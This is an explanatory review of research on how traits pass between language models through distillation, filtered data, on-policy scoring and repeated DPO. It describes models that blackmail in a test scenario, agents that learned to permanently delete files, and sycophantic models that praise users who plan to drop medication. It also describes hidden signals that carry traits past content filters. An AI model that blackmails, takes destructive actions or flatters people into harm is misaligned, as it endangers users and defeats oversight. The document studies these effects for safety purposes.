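The first teacher was Google's Gemma 3, which is known for sounding distressed when it fails. An AI judge removed every answer with any trace of negative emotion, and a pretrained Qwen model from Alibaba trained on the rest. The student still expressed more negative emotion than a control student taught by Llama. One student wrote, "My mind is going around the drain." But such outbursts were rare. The student's negative emotion averaged only 0.68 out of 10 in intensity, and it sounded much less distressed than Gemma.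 Stricter filtering removed about twice as many answers but lowered the average only to 0.63.

The tendency to blackmail passed from the teacher, Gemma 4, to one student but not to another. Gemma blackmailed almost every time in a version of the scenario that gave it a conflicting goal. A Qwen student did so only 0–1% of the time. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which was already a finished chat model, rose from about 5% to 26% over three training runs. The Qwen student may have been less able to handle the scenario, but this is unclear because both students engaged with it and both used its tools inconsistently.

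Deleting 844 role-play prompts left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a Qwen chat model, which rarely blackmails, lowered the rate to 9%. This closely matches the Gemini result, although replacement didn't remove the whole effect.

The third disposition was a tendency to deny documented facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The teacher, a Qwen chat model, denied about 44% of these facts. A small Llama model from Meta denied about 1% before training on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterwards, even though a filter had removed the only four answers, out of 20,000, on sensitive Chinese subjects.

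Adding 660 prompts about China had a large effect, but its direction depended on which model answered them. The Llama student denied 48% of the facts when trained on Qwen's answers, but only about 5% when trained on answers from Gemma, which is more honest on this subject.

The researcher couldn't test whether doubt about the date also passes between families, because none of the possible teachers showed it. Three newer Gemini models didn't either, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

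### Agents that learned to delete things

A bad habit can do more damage in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent acts on real files and accounts. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a Llama model to delete things by giving it 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, such as dealing with a spam account. This model then wrote plans for harmless tasks. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete", "wipe" or "trash", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

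In ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, this student could delete something or take a milder step. It chose to destroy something first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original Llama. The student's rate ranged from 9% to 60% across three training runs. These averages come from a revised version of the study, which used a larger test and found smaller effects than the first version.

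Some of the increase did not come from the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher had learned harmless random tasks also chose destruction 16% of the time. All the fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and their students apparently learned to act immediately.

The researchers therefore built a second test, in which agents could investigate a problem before acting and their actions took effect. The biased teacher's students permanently destroyed something in 34% of attempts, compared with 6% for the original Llama and 11% for the students of a teacher that had learned the same tasks with reversible actions. The students still mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete things.

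The evidence for transfer between families is weaker. Qwen students of the biased Llama teacher chose destruction 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, but one of the three students did so only 3.6% of the time. Learning to act quickly could alone explain the nine-point increase, since it seems to have added 15 points in the Llama control. In a separate test, the teacher had a habit of using the command "chmod" first on tasks involving file permissions. A Qwen student did this on 45% of tasks and the original Qwen on none, but there were only 20 tasks.

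Dang and colleagues couldn't find what in the training data passed on the habit. An AI auditor removed only one more plan out of 1,200, and the students remained just as destructive. The actions in the plans that passed the filter tended to have milder consequences than those in the control teacher's plans, so a student that copied them would have become more cautious.

The filter may have carried information, because it discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the remaining prompts could indicate what was missing. But larger Qwen teachers also passed the habit on to students based on the same model, even though the filter kept most of those teachers' plans.

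### A teacher that never writes the answers

In these experiments, the student trains on text that its teacher wrote. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also tested *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them. For each word the student writes, the score is:

log *P*<sub>teacher</sub>(word) − log *P*<sub>student</sub>(word)

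If the student gave a word a 10% chance and the teacher would have given it 20%, the score is about 0.69, and training makes the student more likely to write that word again. If the teacher would instead have given it 5%, the score is about −0.69, and training makes the student less likely to write it.

Askin and colleagues made teachers misaligned by training them on harmful answers of one kind, such as bad medical advice. The students started as copies of the original aligned model and worked only on harmless prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time and the teachers 83%. The students' rates depended on the training method and the prompts:

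| Training method | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the teacher's answers | 58% | 26% |
| Match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word in those answers | 72% | 32% |
| Write its own answers, which the teacher scores | 67% | 25% |

Students became just as misaligned when the researchers removed misaligned answers before they could affect training. The researchers did this to test whether the students were becoming misaligned because they occasionally wrote something harmful themselves and a misaligned teacher gave it a high score. The filter discarded 15–20% of the answers, and the comparison kept the number of passes through the prompts the same.

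Because the teacher no longer has to write the answers, the researchers could also separate the teacher's influence from the text's. In one experiment with Qwen3-14B, the student learned to match the probabilities of a teacher that had been trained to give harmful medical tutoring. The student gave harmful medical tutoring 65% of the time when that teacher had also written the answers, and 62% when the answers came from a model trained to write bad summaries about sport. When the sport model was the teacher and the harmful tutor wrote the answers, the rate was 5%. The teacher determined what kind of misalignment the student picked up, and the text mainly affected how much.

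In these experiments, the student wrote the text and the teacher influenced the student through scores, so a developer can't rely on checking the text. The students all had the same base model as their teacher, so the experiments don't show that on-policy transfer would work between model families.

### Do filters miss mild examples?

Filtering may fail because some answers show the disposition too faintly for a filter to detect. Gemma might sound slightly discouraged in thousands of answers without seeming distressed in any one of them. Google DeepMind considers this a possible explanation for its results. It is also the simplest explanation, because it assumes nothing unusual about how models learn.

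If this explanation is right, a strict enough filter should work. The stricter filter for Gemma's answers made little difference, but almost all the extra answers it removed were borderline cases, and fainter cases could have remained. The denials about China are harder to explain this way, since almost none of the answers concerned China. But Qwen's caution about China might show in how it writes about other governments, and early follow-up work suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible.

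### Does the student infer a character?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a broader explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. A pretrained model has learned to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters. In their view, fine-tuning on an answer makes the model more like the sort of character who would give that answer, including in ways the answer doesn't show. For example, training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to answer that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 19th century.

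The same answer can suggest a different character depending on the circumstances. Training on insecure code doesn't make a model broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code. A programmer who secretly adds a security flaw seems malicious, but one who adds it on request is only following instructions.

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* compares a model trained on another model's answers to a biographer who gets to know someone by reading everything they wrote. Deleting one chapter wouldn't change the biographer's impression much.

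A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could produce the Gemini results. Suppose a student initially considers two characters equally likely, a dramatic one that would blackmail and a plain one that wouldn't. Each of Gemini's 540 role-play answers is 3% more likely to come from the dramatic character, and each of its other 9,460 answers is only 0.1% more likely to. The other answers alone multiply the odds in favour of the dramatic character by:

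1.001<sup>9,460</sup> ≈ 13,000

The student therefore settles on the dramatic character even if a developer deletes every role-play answer, but replacing those answers can reverse the result. The role-play answers would multiply the odds in favour of the dramatic character by 1.03<sup>540</sup>, or about 8.6 million. If a plain model writes them instead, and each is 3% more likely to come from the plain character, they divide those odds by 8.6 million, which leaves odds of about 670 to 1 in favour of the plain character.

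When Google DeepMind mixed Gemini's answers with Olmo's at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, whereas the odds in this calculation would change suddenly as a developer replaced more of the answers. A smaller share of Gemini's answers was enough to produce blackmail. The team also argues that the three traits it studied behaved too differently for the student to have inferred a single quality of "Gemini-ness".

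The Qwen student also doesn't seem to become gloomy by working out that it is imitating Gemma and recalling Gemma's reputation. When the researcher who tested Gemma removed every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma, the student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but remained just as gloomy. It could still have inferred a gloomy character from the tone of the answers.

Marks and colleagues aren't sure how completely their theory explains the behaviour of AI assistants. The theory is also hard to distinguish from the explanation based on mild examples, because a slightly gloomy answer is both a mild example of gloom and evidence of a gloomy character.

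### Could the signal be hidden?

Subliminal learning would explain why filters fail, but Cloud and colleagues' theorem applies only if the teacher and student start with the same weights. Google DeepMind therefore counts the different starting points of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash as evidence against this explanation.

The Gemini result isn't conclusive by itself, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other through numbers, and two Gemini models might be similar enough to do the same. Gemma and Qwen, or Qwen and Llama, are much less likely to be similar enough.

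Other kinds of hidden signal don't need a shared starting point. The ordinary answers that Hu and colleagues selected with one model also made unrelated models more sycophantic. All these models learned from large amounts of human writing, so they may make similar associations between a style of answer and a trait, including some that people don't notice. This kind of signal depends on meaning, unlike the one in the number lists, but a person could still read every answer without noticing it.

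Hidden signals can also be hard to block between models that start out the same. According to *The Balloon Effect* (2026), when researchers block one route for a hidden trait, it can move to another. With number lists from teachers that preferred ravens or snails, leaving the most revealing 12% of tokens out of training reduced the transfer to about 14% of its usual strength. But in other data, fixing the values that carried a trait did not stop teachers from influencing their students.

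### A child and an anxious parent

If a father checks the locks twice, arrives at stations an hour early and reads every warning label, his daughter may conclude that the world is dangerous and become nervous about flying, even if the family has never flown. Her brain differs from his, but she can still learn this from him because she understands what his behaviour implies. In this respect, transfer between model families is more like human learning than transfer through number lists is.

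But the daughter can recognise that her father is anxious without becoming anxious herself. If the persona theory is right, the training from which a student model learns its teacher's character also makes the student act like the teacher. The daughter can also ask her father why he worries, watch what happens when he forgets to check the locks, and compare him with calmer adults. A student model has only its training data, and developers can replace hundreds of the teacher's answers with another model's before training begins.

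## Does an inherited disposition fade, hold or grow over many generations?

Most of the experiments on teachers and students stop after one round of training. Developers don't, and if each new model trains on the previous one's writing, a disposition could vanish within a few rounds or still be there many models later. Vo and colleagues followed a preference that the training data hides through ten generations. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed dispositions that the data displays. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.)

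### Ten generations of number lists

Vo and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 pairs of questions and answers. The questions ranged from "What is your favorite animal?" to "What's on your mind?", and every answer was about owls. This teacher then continued 30,000 short lists of numbers, and a filter removed any that contained something other than numbers. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the remaining lists. That student then wrote the lists for the next student, and so on for ten generations. They ran three of these lineages, each with its own teacher.

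When asked to choose an animal, the three teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Their first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth-generation students did so in 21.1%. The untreated Qwen model never mentioned owls.

The first step was by far the most costly, but it was also different from the others. The teachers had learned their preference from text about owls, and every later model learned it from numbers. The nine steps after that are a better guide to what one more generation costs. Over those steps the rate fell to 21.1/55.6, or 38%, of its starting value. If each step kept the same fraction, that fraction would be:

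0.38<sup>1/9</sup> ≈ 0.90

So each step kept about 90% of the behaviour on average, with 88%, 90% and 92% in the separate lineages. At a steady 90%, the rate of the behaviour would halve about every six or seven generations.

On average, each step kept about 86% of the behaviour up to generation five and 93% after that. In Reali and Griffiths's formula, a chain closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to the learners' prior at every step. A loss of 10% per step would fit learners whose prior counts for about a ninth as much as the data they read, but the formula doesn't explain why the losses would shrink. The apparent change may be due to chance, because each generation's rate comes from only 180 answers.

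### A preference that doesn't show

Vo and colleagues also measured the preference inside the network. Much as Blank and colleagues had done, they subtracted the untreated model's activity from each teacher's to find the direction in which training on owls had moved it. They then measured how far each student had moved in the direction found from the two teachers outside its lineage, so that quirks of its own lineage's teacher couldn't affect the score.

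| Generation | Answers that mention owls | Internal shift, compared with the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 55.6% | 71–80% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 56–58% |

The internal shift faded much more slowly than the behaviour. One likely reason is that a model names the owl only when it favours owls over every other animal, so a moderate leaning towards owls may rarely show. A steering experiment by Vo and colleagues fits this explanation. They added the difference between each generation-ten student and the untreated model to the untreated model's activity while it answered. The untreated model mentioned owls in 21% of its answers at one strength, but in only about 3% at half that strength.

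The gap between the two measures was widest when the researchers removed Qwen's standard system prompt, which had been present throughout training. Without it, none of the 180 answers from the students of generation ten mentioned an owl. But on all 20 questions, their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers', by a little over a quarter as much. A control lineage that had never had an owl-loving teacher showed almost no shift.

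Without the system prompt, even the first generation of students mentioned owls only twice in 180 answers, although the teachers still did so in about 80% of theirs. The students had therefore not lost the preference gradually. When told that they were ChatGPT, they mentioned owls three times in 180 answers. The simplest explanation, which Vo and colleagues favour, is that the students learned the preference together with the prompt they were trained under. Removing the prompt also reduced their internal shift to about 30% of its usual size, which may have been too little to change an answer.

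A shift in the right direction doesn't prove that a model prefers owls, because the students also scored positively on a decoy direction unrelated to owls. The steering experiment is better evidence. When the researchers steered the untreated model with a student's difference, it mentioned owls in 19% of its answers without the system prompt, while the student itself mentioned none in that setting. Steering at the same strength with differences from the control models never produced a mention of owls. However, the steering was almost as large as the network's normal activity at that layer, so the experiment shows what the student's changes can do when amplified, not what they do by themselves.

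Vo and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether a student that never mentions owls can still pass the preference on. If it can, a lineage might appear to lose a disposition and later regain it under a different prompt.

### Slow decay or a floor?

Ten generations are too few to tell whether the owls would eventually disappear. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the rate of owl mentions, one falling towards zero and the other towards a floor. They estimated the floor at 23%, roughly the rate the lineages had already reached. The second curve fits somewhat better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. But each generation depends on the one before, so ten points from a chain provide less evidence than ten independent measurements, and the researchers treat the floor only as a possibility.

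The shift on the internal measure shows no sign of reaching a floor. It follows a power law, shrinking by about 7% each time the number of generations doubles. A curve fitted to the first seven generations predicted the next three to within half a percentage point. If the trend continued, the shift would still be 51% of the teacher's at generation 30 and 45% at generation 100. These projections go far beyond the ten generations measured, but they suggest that a hidden disposition could take a very long time to wear off.

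The theorem of Cloud and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't establish how much of a preference the student keeps. If each generation loses a little of the preference, it can eventually disappear.

The choice of teachers may also have made the preference look more durable than it usually is. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight always mentioned owls, but the share of their number lists that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Some teachers kept writing words when asked for numbers. The researchers chose two of their three lineages because most of those teachers' lists passed the filter.

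They also ran a lineage from the worst teacher, which yielded only 444 usable lists, and its first student did not pick up the preference. The shortage of data seems to have been enough to cause this. Students trained on just 444 lists from one of the successful teachers mentioned owls in 4% of answers to another set of questions, compared with 37% for a student trained on all of that teacher's lists and 2.5% for the untreated model. A lineage can therefore lose a hidden disposition in one generation if the developer happens to collect little data.

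These results cover one harmless preference in one model, trained with one kind of LoRA. Every student also started as a copy of the same base model, which is the condition most favourable to hidden transmission.

### When the data displays the disposition

Roe and colleagues tested seven dispositions, including sycophancy, hopelessness, contempt for humanity and a readiness to give bad financial advice. A model with the disposition they call "lucky" answers practical questions with superstitious optimism, and one with "bliss" talks like a mystic. They trained a first model on a few examples of the disposition and had it answer everyday questions about work, health and relationships. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, had it write its own, and repeated the process. They did not remove the answers that showed the disposition.

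GPT-4o-mini scored each model from 1 to 100 on how strongly it showed the disposition and on how much sense its output made. Roe and colleagues counted a disposition as growing if a model from the fourth cycle or later scored at least 15 points higher on it than the first model.

Dispositions mostly held steady with enough training data, usually faded with less, and rarely grew. When each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in one set of runs it persisted for 20 cycles.

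A few hundred answers that displayed bliss therefore preserved it better than many thousands of number lists preserved a love of owls. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures. But the difference is to be expected if a mystical answer about making friends reveals far more about its author than a list of numbers does.

Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents instead of conversations, to imitate text collected from the web. In 270 runs of this test, with three dispositions and four models, the disposition grew in 12 (4%). In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew when each generation trained on 30 documents, but held steady or faded when it trained on 50.

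### Does growth happen by chance?

Tiny changes in the training data could reverse the result. In one case, the lucky disposition grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and each later model trained on 30 or 40 answers. When the first model trained on 26 examples instead, the score fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

Roe and colleagues then repeated the conversational runs in which a disposition had grown, changing only the random seeds. The disposition grew again in 43 of 170 attempts that started from the same first model, but in only 1 of 170 when they retrained the first model too.

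This second figure partly reflects how hard it was to give the first model the disposition. In the hopelessness runs, for example, 14 training examples barely produced it and 18 produced it strongly. A retrained model often acquired the disposition too weakly for it to grow.

With only 30 or 40 answers per generation, chance probably explains many of these results, as it can in Boyd and Richerson's small groups of people. If a few unusual answers enter a small sample by chance, the next model learns from them, with few other answers to balance them. But chance alone can't explain the growth in hopelessness, which occurred again in 20 of 30 attempts from the same first models.

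Some of the hopeless models had become stuck in loops, repeating that they were sorry or had tried everything. Once a model writes mostly in loops, its successor has little else to learn from. The lucky models ended up writing little but luck-related emojis, such as four-leaf clovers. Roe and colleagues argue that this loss of coherence is a natural protection, because a developer would notice such output.

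It protects less well against sycophancy, because the most sycophantic models became repetitive but stayed fluent. When users said they planned to stop taking their medication or to replace surgery with essential oils, the models praised them and never advised against these plans. A developer could easily mistake one of these answers for ordinary encouragement.

### Learning from comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning trains a student towards a fixed target, the answers its teacher wrote. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) instead trains it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers use methods like this to train models on people's preferences.

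Let *P* be the probability that the model gives an answer, and *P*<sub>0</sub> the probability that it gave the answer before this round of training. The margin for a pair is:

*m* = *β* × [ log (*P*(chosen)/*P*<sub>0</sub>(chosen)) − log (*P*(rejected)/*P*<sub>0</sub>(rejected)) ]

Training is designed to reduce the loss, −log *σ*(*m*), where *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The setting *β* controls how strongly the method penalizes movement away from the model's starting point.

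Before training changes any probabilities, *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. With *β* at 0.1, *m* rises to 0.14 and the loss falls only to 0.63. Under DPO, widening the difference always lowers the loss further, whereas a student trained to copy answers has no further loss to reduce once it matches them.

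Roe and colleagues used this method to imitate users who consistently prefer the newest model. In each cycle, the latest model wrote the chosen answers, and the original model, which didn't have the disposition, wrote the rejected ones. In the main version, they then trained the latest model further, so its weights carried over from cycle to cycle.

Dispositions now grew reliably. The lucky disposition grew in every run with at least 80 pairs of answers per cycle, sometimes until it could hardly become more extreme. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. The judge could still make sense of most of the lucky models' answers, which at first became more varied. The damage was subtler than in the other experiments. Sentences such as one blissful model's "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." show how much shorter the writing had become by the fourth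 cycle.

When each cycle instead restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The score still rose only with a large set of pairs and a learning rate that stayed high throughout training, and it stopped rising after the second cycle.

To see why restarting matters, suppose (with invented numbers) that the original model scores 20 for luckiness and one cycle of DPO can raise a model's score by about 10 points. If each cycle starts from the previous model's weights, the scores rise to about 30, 40, 50 and so on, whereas restarting from the original model keeps every score at about 30. The penalty set by *β* doesn't prevent the growth in the first case, because it measures distance from the current cycle's starting model, which changes each cycle.

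Carrying weights over was not enough by itself to make a disposition grow reliably. Roe and colleagues found no growth when they carried weights over while training on documents. In ordinary fine-tuning for hopelessness, carrying weights over changed which runs showed growth but not the overall pattern. In these experiments, dispositions grew reliably only when the training method rewarded difference and the model built on its earlier changes.

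This growth is also not purely inheritance, because the model keeps its weights. But the process is realistic, since companies repeatedly update models on user feedback. Roe and colleagues suggest that developers limit the number of successive rounds of preference training and watch for faults that users tend to like, such as exaggerated positivity.

Real users don't always choose the newest model's answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) describes a less artificial case, in which a reward model chose between new answers that Llama-3-8B wrote in each round. Repeated rounds of DPO strengthened the model's formatting habits much more than a single round on existing answers did. After the first 20,000 pairs, the habits were about as strong as after 60,000 pairs in the single round. But the reward model itself favored certain formatting, so this is evidence that repetition strengthens a reward's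 effect, not that a model's habits grow without a reward.

### What does restarting erase?

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) compared the two procedures using facts instead of dispositions. Le trained the small model OPT-125m on where 2,000 fictional people lived. In each of ten generations, 30% of the training text stated the truth and the previous generation's model wrote the rest. In the later generations, models that restarted each time got about 19% of the facts right, while models that kept their weights got 65% right. When 40% of the people moved house between generations, the models that kept their weights still got more right, but they gave a former address for 21% of people, compared with 8% for the models that restarted.

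Keeping the weights was worse for knowledge that the original model already had. In a test on scientific abstracts, models that kept their weights became steadily worse at predicting rare words. Models that restarted soon levelled off, apparently because each one recovered the vocabulary from OPT's original training. Restarting thus restores what the original model had and removes whatever else the training text fails to pass on. Qwen had no habit of mentioning owls, so that preference could pass from one generation to the next only through the number lists, whereas restarting would restore a disposition that the original model already had.

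Gender bias is one such disposition. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on biographies, then on biographies that it had partly written itself, for five rounds. They measured the gap in how well it recognised men's and women's professions, for example how often it correctly identified male and female nurses. When the model completed the openings of real biographies, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 if each round continued from the previous round's weights, and to 17.9 if each round restarted. With restarts, most of the rise came in the first round, and there was no clear trend afterwards.

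Proskurina and colleagues conclude that carrying weights over makes bias grow more strongly and steadily than restarting does. The results from their other method of writing biographies, which gave the model three real examples to imitate, don't support this, because the gap score ended at 18.9 with restarts and 13.5 with carried-over weights. But by then the model that kept its weights was doing no better than guessing on a test of general knowledge, so its lower score is weak evidence of fairness.

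In the earlier study of political bias, the model also had a lean before the experiment began. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 1,518 news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Before this training, a classifier rated 47% of the articles GPT-2 wrote as right-leaning and about 5% as left-leaning. Training on the balanced articles raised the right-leaning share to 54%, and repeated training on GPT-2's own articles raised it to a peak of 68% in generation six.

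The design probably encouraged this, because GPT-2 always wrote the word with the highest probability instead of choosing partly at random. Like a very low temperature setting, this exaggerates whatever is already most common. Vo and colleagues let their models choose numbers at random according to their probabilities, which doesn't favour the majority in the same way.

Keeping 10% of the real, human-written articles in every round reversed the rightward trend, and the right-leaning share fell to 42% by generation ten. The same remedy failed in a second experiment, which began with only centrist articles. The centrist share still rose from 73% to 88%, although the text stayed coherent. The real articles were also centrist, so mixing them in reinforced the bias.

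### Compared with the dark room

In the dark room, Jacobs and Campbell's groups kept giving exaggerated estimates for four or five generations after the last confederate had left. The preference for owls lasted longer, as its rate was still about 30% at generation five and it had not disappeared by generation ten. In both cases, an arbitrary tendency gradually weakened but persisted among learners who had no direct contact with its source.

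The two rates of decay measure different things, though. Jacobs and Campbell recorded how far people thought the light had moved, while Vo and colleagues counted answers that mentioned owls. The amount of learning in each generation also differed greatly. A newcomer to the dark room heard a few dozen estimates before the next person arrived, whereas the first students of the teachers that favored owls trained on about 20,000 to 29,000 lists.

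The most important difference is that newcomers to the dark room could check the group's estimates against the light, whereas the students in the owl lineages trained only on their predecessor's numbers. Only the base model they started as, and any part of the preference that the number lists failed to carry, pulled the students away from owls. Newcomers could also hear estimates from more than one person who had been there longer, while each student had a single predecessor.

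Restarting each student from the base model makes it more like a newcomer to the dark-room experiment, since neither has been through the earlier generations. But the students all start as the same model, whereas people differ in eyesight, confidence and willingness to disagree. Training each student on some answers about animals from an untreated model, as well as on its predecessor's lists, would match the experiment more closely. The preference for owls would then probably fade faster.

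## Can developers' choices of data and rewards make a disposition spread?

In the owl lineages, no step favoured owls after the first teacher, so the preference had no particular reason to spread. Companies choose more actively by rewarding some answers, reusing good ones as training data and changing course when users complain. In April 2026, OpenAI described how choices like these had apparently led its models to mention goblins very often. This is the best-documented case of an odd habit spreading across released models.

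### How the goblins multiplied

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include them. Both had become more common, but the increase didn't look alarming.

A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, mentions of goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all the others.

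The habit also increased with some other personalities, but by less. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins 3,881% more often than GPT-5.2 with the Nerdy personality, 737% more often with Quirky, 265% with Friendly and 64% with the default. With Efficient and Professional, it mentioned them less often.

OpenAI then compared answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning, checking those that mentioned goblins or gremlins against other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

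OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so the reward alone didn't explain why the model mentioned goblins without that prompt. But during training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. It added that reusing the model's answers that mention goblins as fine-tuning data can strengthen the habit further.

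OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then, however, GPT-5.5 was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Besides the goblins and gremlins in its fine-tuning data, OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

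As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention these creatures, or any others, unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction in full. OpenAI doesn't seem to have reported whether its later models still have the habit.

### What did OpenAI actually show?

OpenAI measured how often its models mentioned goblins, which answers the reward favoured and what the fine-tuning data contained. It inferred that the reward started the habit and that reusing answers in the fine-tuning data helped spread it. Both inferences are plausible, but OpenAI didn't report an experiment that separated the effect of the reward from that of the reused answers.

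GPT-5.5 could have acquired the habit in at least three ways. It could have learned the habit from the answers in its fine-tuning data, which would be inheritance. The Nerdy reward could have reinforced the habit directly, since GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI discovered the problem. Or, if OpenAI built GPT-5.5 from an earlier model that already had the habit, it could have kept the habit in its weights. To find out how much the data mattered, OpenAI would have to train the model twice with the same rewards, once with the goblin answers and once with goblin-free answers in their place.

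The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how strongly the reward favoured goblins. Mentions of goblins could also rise by "nearly the same relative proportion" with and without the Nerdy prompt but still differ greatly in number. If they rose from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000 without it, both would have risen tenfold. In the released models, the proportions were not similar: mentions rose by 3,881% for Nerdy and 64% for the default. This may be because one comparison follows models during training and the other compares two releases in use.

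There is separate evidence that a reward can change behaviour outside the situations where developers apply it. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) rewarded the open model GPT-OSS-20B for traits such as truthfulness, and the model also improved in subject areas left out of the training. The effect was much weaker in the other models they tried.

The habit was unusually easy to find, because anyone can search for the word "goblin". *The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that most side effects of rewards will be harder to find. For example, a reward might change how a model frames ambiguous questions, and no single word would reveal this. The essay suggests that such side effects are much more common than the ones people notice. This is a guess, but developers who look for habits mainly by searching for particular words are likely to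 miss habits that don't involve them.

### Why an unwanted habit can spread

OpenAI rewarded its model for playful answers, and the model also began mentioning goblins. In Boyd and Richerson's terms, the reward acted as a direct bias. But an answer has many features, and any that tend to accompany the favoured one will spread with it.

The audit can't show which feature the reward favoured. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, so it might have scored just as well without the goblin. OpenAI could test this by changing "chaos goblin" to "bug" in thousands of answers, leaving everything else alone, and scoring them again. If the reward favours playfulness in general, deleting the goblins won't change that, and the model may develop another playful tic.

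In *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird*, Oks (2026) compares the goblins to customs that people copy without knowing what they are for. Farmers in ancient Mesoamerica soaked maize in water and ash, which released nutrients and protected them from a fatal deficiency disease. They also blew on the maize before cooking it, which did nothing. Since nobody could tell which step kept people healthy, it made sense to copy them all. Oks argues that a model is in a similar position when it receives one score for a long answer, because the score doesn't show which part earned it.

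The comparison fits the reward well, although the farmers were copying successful people, which is indirect bias. It is less certain that the comparison fits what happened afterwards. Oks states as fact that reused outputs magnified such quirks with each generation, but OpenAI found the outputs in the data without measuring their effect.

A model can also pick up an unwanted habit from the way developers assemble its data, even if no reward favours it. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers combine many separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If questions in a certain format usually come with corrections, a model may learn to "correct" anything in that format, including true statements. Murray and colleagues found behaviour of this general kind in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, and often traced it to datasets that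 were unbalanced or left too much unspecified.

### How strong does selection have to be?

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when a favoured habit spreads. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that contain a goblin. A filter is 1 + *s* times as likely to keep an answer with a goblin as one without, so *s* measures the advantage that selection gives the habit. The answers that the filter keeps make up a share *r* of the next model's training data, and the rest is writing without goblins. If the next model copies its data faithfully, its share of goblin answers is:

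*p*′ = *r*·*p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *s*·*p*)

Suppose 10 of every 100 answers contain a goblin and *s* is 0.5. The 10 goblin answers then count as much as 15 ordinary ones, so their share after filtering is 15/105, or 14.3%. If *r* is 0.9, goblin-free writing dilutes this to 12.9%.

When the habit is rare, the bottom of the fraction is close to 1, and the share is multiplied by about *r*(1 + *s*) in each generation. A rare habit therefore spreads only if *s* is greater than 1/*r* − 1, which is about 0.11 when *r* is 0.9. If it does spread, it settles at:

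*p*\* = (*r*(1 + *s*) − 1) / *s*

| Advantage *s* | Long-run share of goblin answers when *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.1 | None |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 70% |
| 2 | 85% |

With *s* at 0.5, a habit that starts in 1% of answers reaches 16% after ten generations and 60% after twenty. Under direct bias alone, even a slight advantage would eventually spread a habit to everyone. Here, because some of the data is clean writing, a rare habit spreads only if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which rises quickly with the share of clean writing. If half the data is free of goblins, the filter must favour the habit by more than two to one for it to spread.

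The share *r* can also stand for imperfect copying. The owl lineages kept about 90% of their preference per generation, so a filter favouring owls by only about 11% would have been enough to offset the loss.

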